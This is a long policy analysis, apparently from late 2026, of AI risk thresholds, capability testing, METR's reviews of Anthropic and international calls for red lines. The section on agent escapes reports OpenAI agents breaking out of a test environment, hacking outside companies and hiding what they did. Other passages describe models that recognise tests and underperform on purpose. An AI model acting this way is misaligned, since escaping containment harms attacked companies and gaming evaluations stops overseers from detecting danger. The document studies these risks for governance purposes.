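Reporting has some benefits even if nobody checks the answers. Organisations told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues add that business customers can use the reports when they choose a supplier, and that developers can learn from one another. After an accident, journalists and regulators can also compare a published statement with the facts.

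The reports seem to have a small audience so far. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI community, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. If customers and investors don't read the reports, a company gains little by having better practices than its competitors.

The main objection is that if nobody checks a company's report, the company can benefit as much from writing well as from good practice. A company that candidly describes a weakness may look worse than one that gives vague assurances. Participants in the first round made a similar argument against ranking the reports, saying it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. Their concern is valid, but it is a stronger argument for verifying the answers than for not comparing them. Bogen and colleagues also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps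 in their practices.

Checks would be hard to add to a voluntary scheme. Auditing costs money, and a company that expected a poor result could decline to take part. Meta and xAI already don't take part. The OECD has therefore made reports easier to complete and compare, without requiring proof. Tick-boxes now let it count practices, as Russo and Choi did for agents, but ticking a box takes a company less time than writing a convincing explanation.

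Japan's guide draws on the first-round reports to show newcomers what good answers contain. This may spread good practices, but a company could also copy the language without adopting the practices it describes.

The OECD could make the answers on thresholds more useful by asking each developer whether any of its models had crossed one of its thresholds in the past year, and what it did in response. Outsiders could compare the answer with the test results that developers publish when they release a model. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but readers could find out whether those thresholds had affected what the companies did.

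### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD also has voluntary due diligence guidance for companies on responsible AI, which suggests "risk-tolerance thresholds" for sorting risks. Its digital policy and investment committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026. The investment committee took part because the guidance takes an approach that the OECD already recommends to multinational companies in industries such as mining and clothing, and extends it to AI. Under this approach, a company looks for harm that it causes or is connected to through its suppliers and customers, deals with the most severe harm first, and helps repair the damage it has caused.

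Companies use the reporting framework to tell the public what they do, while the guidance advises them on what to do and does not require them to file anything with the OECD. The two are compatible, and version 2.0 of the framework has a box for organisations that use the guidance. A company could use the guidance to help set its risk tolerance, then describe that tolerance in its answer to question 1A.

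The guidance may be easier to enforce than the reporting framework, because it builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Governments that adhere to those guidelines must run national contact points, where anyone with a legitimate interest can complain about a company's conduct. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't impose a fine. The reporting framework's published rules include no comparable procedure. A complaint that an AI developer accepts too much risk would still be hard to settle, because the guidance contains no numerical limits.

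## 2025 to 2026: how well fixed numbers and capability tests have held up

The compute thresholds that four governments had adopted and the capability tests that developers rely on both became less reliable in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic trained some leading models with less compute than three of the four thresholds, and evaluators found it harder to tell what new models could do.

### Leading models below 10^26

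Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

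The frontier rules of California and New York do not cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, however capable they are. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But a lower threshold would not by itself make such an escape reportable in California, where a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury.

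Some developers probably use much more compute than Anthropic. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that the research group Epoch AI had estimated about 9.4 × 10^26 training operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate for any model. If that is right, leading models released in the same year differed more than ninefold in training compute. This weakens the argument, common in 2024, that the most capable models are consistently those with the most compute.

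The comparison is rough because Epoch has no compute figure for about half of the 1,102 notable models in its database, including many of the newest, and Anthropic considers outside estimates of its compute too high. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" of its models, so, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, its largest may well be above 10^26.

### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

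To estimate how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then modelled capability like this:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Ho and colleagues found that k, how much a model gains from extra compute, was 0.168, and that b, the quality of the training methods, rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

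At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 6² = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. On Clark's 2024 assumptions about chips and prices, training on 1,000 chips would then take about 40 days instead of four years and cost about $2.9 million instead of $104 million.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama family, and their results ranged from no yearly reduction to a 50-fold one. When they looked at the models with the best training methods, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold. Earlier progress in image classification was slower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to train a classifier to a fixed standard halved every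 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Basis | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^26 | Never |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best training methods | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
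| 50-fold | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These rates describe average performance on many tests, so the cost of a particular dangerous capability could fall faster or more slowly. Small developers benefit only once they learn the better methods, which leading companies try to keep secret. Even so, a legislature can't tell whether a number it writes into a statute will be out of date in seven months or still useful in four years.

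Falling compute requirements also make it harder to enforce an international agreement. Several proposals rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and backslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need so little compute that developers could train them on unmonitored clusters.

### Lowering the number, counting more or looking at the developer

Governments could lower the threshold. Anthropic had supported California's 10^26 as a starting point, but in June 2026 it began recommending 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, that cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Regulators would then have to divide the threshold by about six every year to keep it tied to the same level of danger, and they don't know the true rate. Each cut would also make the threshold cover more harmless models.

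Anthropic's disclosure also shows that the higher EU threshold of 10^26, which Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025, would now miss some leading models.

McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. A company's support for a rule is more credible when the rule would cover more of its own products. But Anthropic already faces a 10^25 threshold in the EU, so the added burden may be small.

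A second option is to count more kinds of computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Some of these techniques are further training, which California already counts and Anthropic included in its figure, so counting it would not bring those Claude models above 10^26.

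Other methods let a model do more computation before it answers. This computation is hard to include in a threshold because users decide how much to ask of a model after its release. Adding it all up would also mostly measure the model's popularity. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, and users request a billion answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. The model would then perform 2 × 10^23 operations a day, so even a harmless chatbot would reach 10^26 in 500 days. A criminal who ran the same model for a week on one difficult attack would barely change the total.

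Regulators could instead count all the compute a company spends on making its models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define what this count should cover in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Counting all of a company's compute would be simplest, but would leave none for safety research outside the limit, so they exclude some kinds of work and accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. A company under a limit would have an incentive to describe its work as safety research, so a regulator would need inspectors who understood the experiments.

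The third option is to regulate large developers. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test improves on California's revenue test because it can cover a well-funded company with few sales. WIRED named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as start-ups that had raised billions of dollars but earned far less than Anthropic.

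A developer's size is easy to check from its accounts, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. In the example above, a company could reproduce a two-year-old frontier capability for about $2.9 million, far below either financial test. Because Anthropic's proposal also keeps a compute test, a very large company would be exempt if it trained all its models just below 10^25. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

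### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure would capture better training methods as well as extra compute, so it would not become outdated as a FLOP count does.

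Kaplan replied that loss does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built using Ho and colleagues' method.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
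| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could encourage companies to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so an international limit would need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

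Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors working inside the companies to check the results. Anthropic had already begun publishing some relevant figures in September, including the share of its AI research that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Kaplan's approach is harder to evade than a single number, but regulators would depend much more on capability tests, which also have problems.

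### Why capability tests have become less informative

A capability test is most useful for showing that a model is safe when the model fails it. If a model can't complete the easier steps of making a biological weapon, it probably can't manage the whole process. Once it completes every step, the test no longer shows how much more the model can do, and evaluators need a harder one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how, as models mastered older tests, developers built harder ones to show that their models had not reached dangerous thresholds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

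A low score on a capability test can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously or do worse on purpose.

Even an honestly obtained test result may not carry over to real use. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's blog, Tiedrich (2026) writes that test results can be inflated and test environments can differ materially from the real world. Current models also perform unevenly, so a model that fails an easy task may still succeed at a harder and more dangerous one.

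Capability tests can still be useful when their results are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show that risk is hard to judge even when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. METR tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident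 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their reason for agreeing is temporary. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and Kinniment and colleagues found that at least some relevant capabilities were improving rapidly.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

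Both findings can be true, since an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before serious danger. But METR could not determine whether the models had crossed the threshold, even with extensive non-public data. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so a comparison of the two reports would have to account for that change.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a foreign government relying on the assessment would have to trust METR's judgement, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

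### How a regulator could decide whether a model crossed a threshold

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 20 of which are above a dangerous capability threshold. The test detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 180. Later, models become better at recognising when they are being tested, and the test detects only 40% of the dangerous ones.

| | Test detects 80% | Test detects 40% |
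|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Total flagged | 25 | 17 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 12 |

The regulator sees only the totals, so a fall from 25 to 17 looks like an improvement in safety, even though three times as many dangerous models have passed. To notice the problem, the regulator would have to check the test itself, for example by running it on models that researchers had trained to hide an ability.

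The effect of a threshold also depends on who must prove whether a model has crossed it. If officials must prove that it has, showing that this is "plausible" will rarely be enough. California's Attorney General would face this problem in suing a developer for ignoring its own threshold. A law could instead treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, as several companies did voluntarily for biological weapons in 2025. This is safer when tests are weak, but as models pass more tests, developers will find it harder to rule out that a threshold has been crossed. Eventually nearly every new model would count as above the threshold, so it would no longer help regulators decide which models need the most attention.

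One compromise would be for officials to match their response to the strength of the evidence, as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. Weak evidence could be enough to require better security or further testing, but withdrawing a model that millions of people use would require stronger evidence.

The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations, so it depends less on developers' reports, but it still needs good tests. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected. Companies' policy proposals may not solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one from OpenAI and found that its provisions for federal law to override state laws were far more detailed than its measurement methods or threshold definitions. Policymakers would have to develop many of those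 methods and definitions themselves.

Tiedrich's roadmap is meant to close this evaluation gap. She sees a growing consensus that the gap is urgent, even among governments that regulate AI very differently. She expects better evaluations to lead to quicker and more confident policy decisions. Countries could use the same evaluations whether they made them mandatory or voluntary, and even if they disagreed about what score is too high.

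### Building resilience when probabilities are unknown

In their December 2026 article on the OECD's blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé distinguish risk from uncertainty, where governments can't reliably estimate a harm's probability, its severity or both. For instance, officials may know that a model can help with certain cyberattacks but not how many more attacks there will be across the economy.

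Waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed, but acting too early could entrench measures that don't work. Régis and colleagues describe a guide from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, that recommends governments make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to change course as they learn more.

The earlier example of cyberattacks on power companies shows the appeal of this approach. The model adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, and each causes $100 million in damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If better backup systems cut the damage from each attack to $20 million, the expected loss falls to $2 million a year. The backups reduce the loss by 80% whether the model adds 0.1 attacks a year or 0.4, so officials can tell that the backups help without knowing how many attacks the model will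 add.

But officials still need a rough probability to decide how much to spend. If the backups cost $5 million a year, they are worth buying when the model adds 0.1 attacks, because they save $8 million, but not when it adds only 0.02 and they save $1.6 million. Some measures avoid this problem by helping against many dangers at once. A power company that can recover quickly from a cyberattack may also recover more quickly from a storm.

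Resilience can't replace thresholds for harms that are very large or irreversible. Good hospitals would reduce deaths from an engineered pandemic, but a government would much rather prevent one. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, recovery may not be possible. The guide's advice also allows for thresholds, because Régis and colleagues argue only against focusing "solely" on predicting probabilities and impacts.

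The two approaches can support each other. A capability threshold could give defenders time to prepare, for instance if a developer had to warn power companies before releasing a model that could find weaknesses in their systems. Better defences could justify a higher threshold, because the same model would do less damage. Growing dependence on AI could justify a lower one. According to the OECD, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so a failure that affected few firms when a government set its threshold could affect many more two years later.

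A country can also strengthen its own defences against models from countries with laxer rules, without waiting for other governments to agree on a threshold. Countries that can't afford such defences would still depend on the limits set where the developers are based.

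## September 2025 to December 2026: calls for red lines and an international body

Scientists from several countries proposed shared limits on AI in 2024. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries suggested an international institution that could respond when AI models cross capability thresholds. By 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such limit.

### The proposed red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement proposing five red lines. Under the proposal, no AI system should:

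- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

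The rule against misleading regulators protects the tests needed to enforce the other rules. Scientists from rival countries agreed on which dangers to rule out, but words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave open exactly where the red lines fall. The signatories also could not commit their governments.

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a broader appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They said governments should build on existing rules and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are "accountable to shared thresholds".

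Governments could do this by harmonising the thresholds that companies already publish. Suppose three developers test their models on the same simulated cyberattacks and set their thresholds at 50%, 65% and 80% of attacks completed. Governments could adopt the strictest threshold, 50%, for all developers. In practice developers use different tests, so governments would first have to agree on a common one.

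Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Less than six weeks before it, the UN Secretary-General was still asking them to start discussing a much looser framework.

The organisers' examples of red lines included bans on letting AI control nuclear launches, on AI that poses as a human without disclosing that it is AI, on self-replication, and on any system that people can't shut down immediately. Critics objected that most of these have no clear trigger. They noted, for instance, that models get better at self-replication tests gradually and that people already use AI for impersonation and surveillance. Supporters replied that safety limits in aviation and nuclear power are also partly arbitrary, and that a technical body could define and update the lines.

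The reply is convincing but incomplete. A somewhat arbitrary limit can still work, as a speed limit does, but someone needs the authority to set it, and governments have not given any international body that authority. The nuclear example has a different problem. The rule is easy to state, but outsiders can't inspect a country's command systems to check whether it complies.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

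In May 2025, before the General Assembly settled the UN panel's mandate, a submission from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested that one of the panel's working groups agree on a definition of risk and offer "possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". The General Assembly instead asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it.

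The panel's first report therefore describes how others use thresholds. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, but that these limits were still "defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification". Experts had made a similar complaint in the OECD's survey two years earlier. The panel also found that governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

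The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it can't assess nuclear command systems or autonomous weapons, both of which are among the organisers' examples of red lines. It also treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit. Its co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both supported the 2025 appeal. They can still campaign for red lines personally, but the panel can't recommend any.

Vocabulary is less settled at the UN than at the OECD. The UN's scientific panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and, unlike the OECD, does not refer to objectives in its definition. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that policy definitions have gradually obscured the role of the people who build AI since 2019. The OECD contributed to this in 2023 when it stopped describing a system's objectives as "human-defined".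 The panel's wording has no legal force, but a government that copied it could have a definition that differs from those of the EU and the Council of Europe.

The Global Dialogue's main strength is the number of countries it brings in. According to the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Geneva talks appear not to have produced shared limits, since Guterres was still asking in November for discussions to begin.

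### How AI agents escaped from tests in 2026

OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also hacked into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, but didn't breach Modal's core platform. A later entry in the same incident database, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the agents had coordinated for months, shared hacking techniques on an internal message board, and also attacked OpenAI's own systems. These details need some caution because AI writes the database's summaries, which don't represent the OECD's official views.

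The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an assessment on 21 September. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal their developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

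A capability threshold covers only one of Bengio's three conditions. Developers have no reliable test for a model's goals, but they control the environment it runs in. A threshold could therefore require much stricter isolation once a model is good enough at hacking, whatever its goals appear to be. The rule would have to apply during development, because the escapes happened before release.

The incident also came close to the 2024 red line on cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. The agents broke into outside companies without human direction, but the reported harm was unauthorised access, with no sign of serious financial loss. The red line concerns what a system is *able* to do, so the lack of evidence of serious loss doesn't settle whether the agents crossed it, and no international body had the job of deciding.

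The escapes probably helped to change the politics. In February 2026, governments at the New Delhi summit had stressed voluntary measures led by industry. By September, world leaders were citing systems that had got around test safeguards and entered real networks. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that month's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The increase is weak evidence of the escapes' influence, because AI had become far more prominent since 2017.

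Some company leaders had also changed their public position. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

### The September call for control

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the day the panel published its assessment. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

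1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

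On launch day, the Finnish list included the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list remained open, so later totals may be higher.

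The third request comes closest to the plan ministers made at Seoul, and it goes further by linking a threshold to an international response, though that response is only a meeting. The leaders didn't specify which capabilities would count, who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what states should do after they met.

Suppose the threshold were a model's ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, and a developer in California found that its newest model could do this. If the United States had not joined the institution, neither the developer nor its government would have to tell anyone, and the other states might learn of the result only when the company released the model. To give an early warning, the institution would need reports from the two countries where most leading developers work.

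The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, but only a law can force an unwilling company to test. Testing before deployment wouldn't by itself have prevented the summer's escapes, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. The tests would also have to take place somewhere the model can't escape from.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the resulting declaration that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All the countries except France had already signed the September call, so the Paris Call added only one government at first. Its larger contribution was to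 bring in companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and stress-test results. If they do, outsiders will learn more than they can from the Hiroshima reports, in which organisations mostly describe their practices.

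Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety centre, criticised the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc also pointed out that the text has no shared risk limits. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

CeSIA's criticism is fair. The signatories promised "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise requires nothing of a company where the government has no such standards. Its force therefore comes mostly from laws such as the EU's AI Act, which already bind companies that have not signed.

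In the version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy leaves out verification. The two texts may just be different drafts, but without verification a common framework would depend on companies' own accounts.

In a video message on 23 November, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets, which would make the commitments stronger. France would probably need the EU's agreement for this, since the AI Act governs access to the whole EU market for AI models.

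### The Bridgetown summit

Macron's message was for a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown. There, Guterres called on UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, "within the next year". He also more cautiously asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen, will have to carry the plan out.

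Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and help for countries that lack the means to take part, but he did not list thresholds. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also thought no single model for dealing with AI risks would suit every country. He recommended comparable evaluations and common terminology, which would let governments compare their findings while keeping their own limits. The OECD has taken much the same approach.

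The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, was more concerned with what a small country could do when something went wrong. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale.

Such a switch could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. It also wouldn't stop an agent that attacks from abroad. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, could have attacked a Barbadian bank. To protect against such attacks, Barbados would need either good defences or enforceable rules in the developer's own country.

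According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share. In the summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, they urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and manage AI.

| Initiative | Supporters when launched | What it proposes on limits |
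|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Scientists, public figures and organisations | A binding line on unacceptable risks, with shared thresholds for developers |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | A possible institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | A common framework for evaluation, without shared risk limits |
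| Guterres's proposal at Bridgetown, November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General | A framework for managing risk; thresholds are not on his list |

### Why the United States and China matter so much

In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, according to the UN panel. The countries behind the September call, all in that last group, can restrict what companies sell to their citizens but have little direct control over what the leading developers train.

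President Trump's order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks to select models, so the US government does not oppose thresholds as such. It objects to outside control, which White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected in New Delhi. In September, Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, judged that US regulators were unlikely to intervene and called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete.

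China has generally supported a central role for the UN. In July 2025 it also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. China and the United States therefore disagree about both who should host an agreement and what it should contain. A July 2026 Brookings briefing was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A UN institution of the kind proposed in September would probably appeal more to China than to the United States, and the reverse may be true of a group that Western governments assemble in Paris.

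Each government also has a reason not to commit to a limit, even if it would prefer that both accepted one. If the United States stops training AI above a certain level and China secretly continues, the United States loses its lead and is no safer. China faces the same risk. An agreement is therefore worth much more to each government if it can check that the other is complying.

### Access as well as safety

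For many poorer countries, lack of access to AI is a problem. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, although he also said it was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety". A treaty that only restricted AI would offer these countries little and could entrench the lead of countries that already have it.

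Models with downloadable weights show how the two aims can conflict. The UN panel points out that such models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that a foreign company can't withdraw them. But their developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. A strict capability threshold for releasing weights would reduce that danger, but would also remove some of the models that give poorer countries independence.

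The aims can also support each other. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that checks its safeguards only in English could conclude that a model is below a risk threshold when it exceeds that threshold in another language. Countries that can test models in their own languages would find such failures, so funding testing in poorer countries would make shared thresholds more accurate everywhere.

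### The problem of verification

Training compute is the easiest quantity for one government to check in another country, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Even so, occasional inspections would not be enough. At the speed Clark assumed for an Nvidia H100, 20,000 chips perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (1.6 × 10^19) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

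Inspectors who came twice a year could miss the whole training run. They would need continuous records from the data centre or the chips, and some assurance that nobody had falsified them. They would also need to know where all the large clusters are.

A capability threshold is even harder to verify. Inspectors would need access to the model, which its developer and government may regard as a commercial or military secret. Even an inspection carried out in good faith could produce the wrong result if the model detected the test and behaved differently. Tests also could not prove that a model would never cross a red line on behaviour, such as self-replication, although one clear observation might prove that it had.

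These problems matter more for some proposals than for others. A shared format for test results can be useful with little verification, but a ban needs a lot of it if anyone who cheats would gain a large advantage.

### A treaty with a compute limit

Supporters of a binding treaty point out that laws in one country don't stop developers in another. They see limits on compute as the most practical option for rivals who don't trust each other, since states can count chips without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. The UN panel reports that ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, TSMC, which produces advanced chips, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, each have at least 80% of their global market. Because so few companies dominate the supply chain, a few governments could track most new AI chips from the factory.

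In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk, published a draft agreement of this kind. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At Clark's speed, 16 chips perform 1.28 × 10^16 operations per second, so an unmonitored cluster would take about two and a half years to reach the limit.

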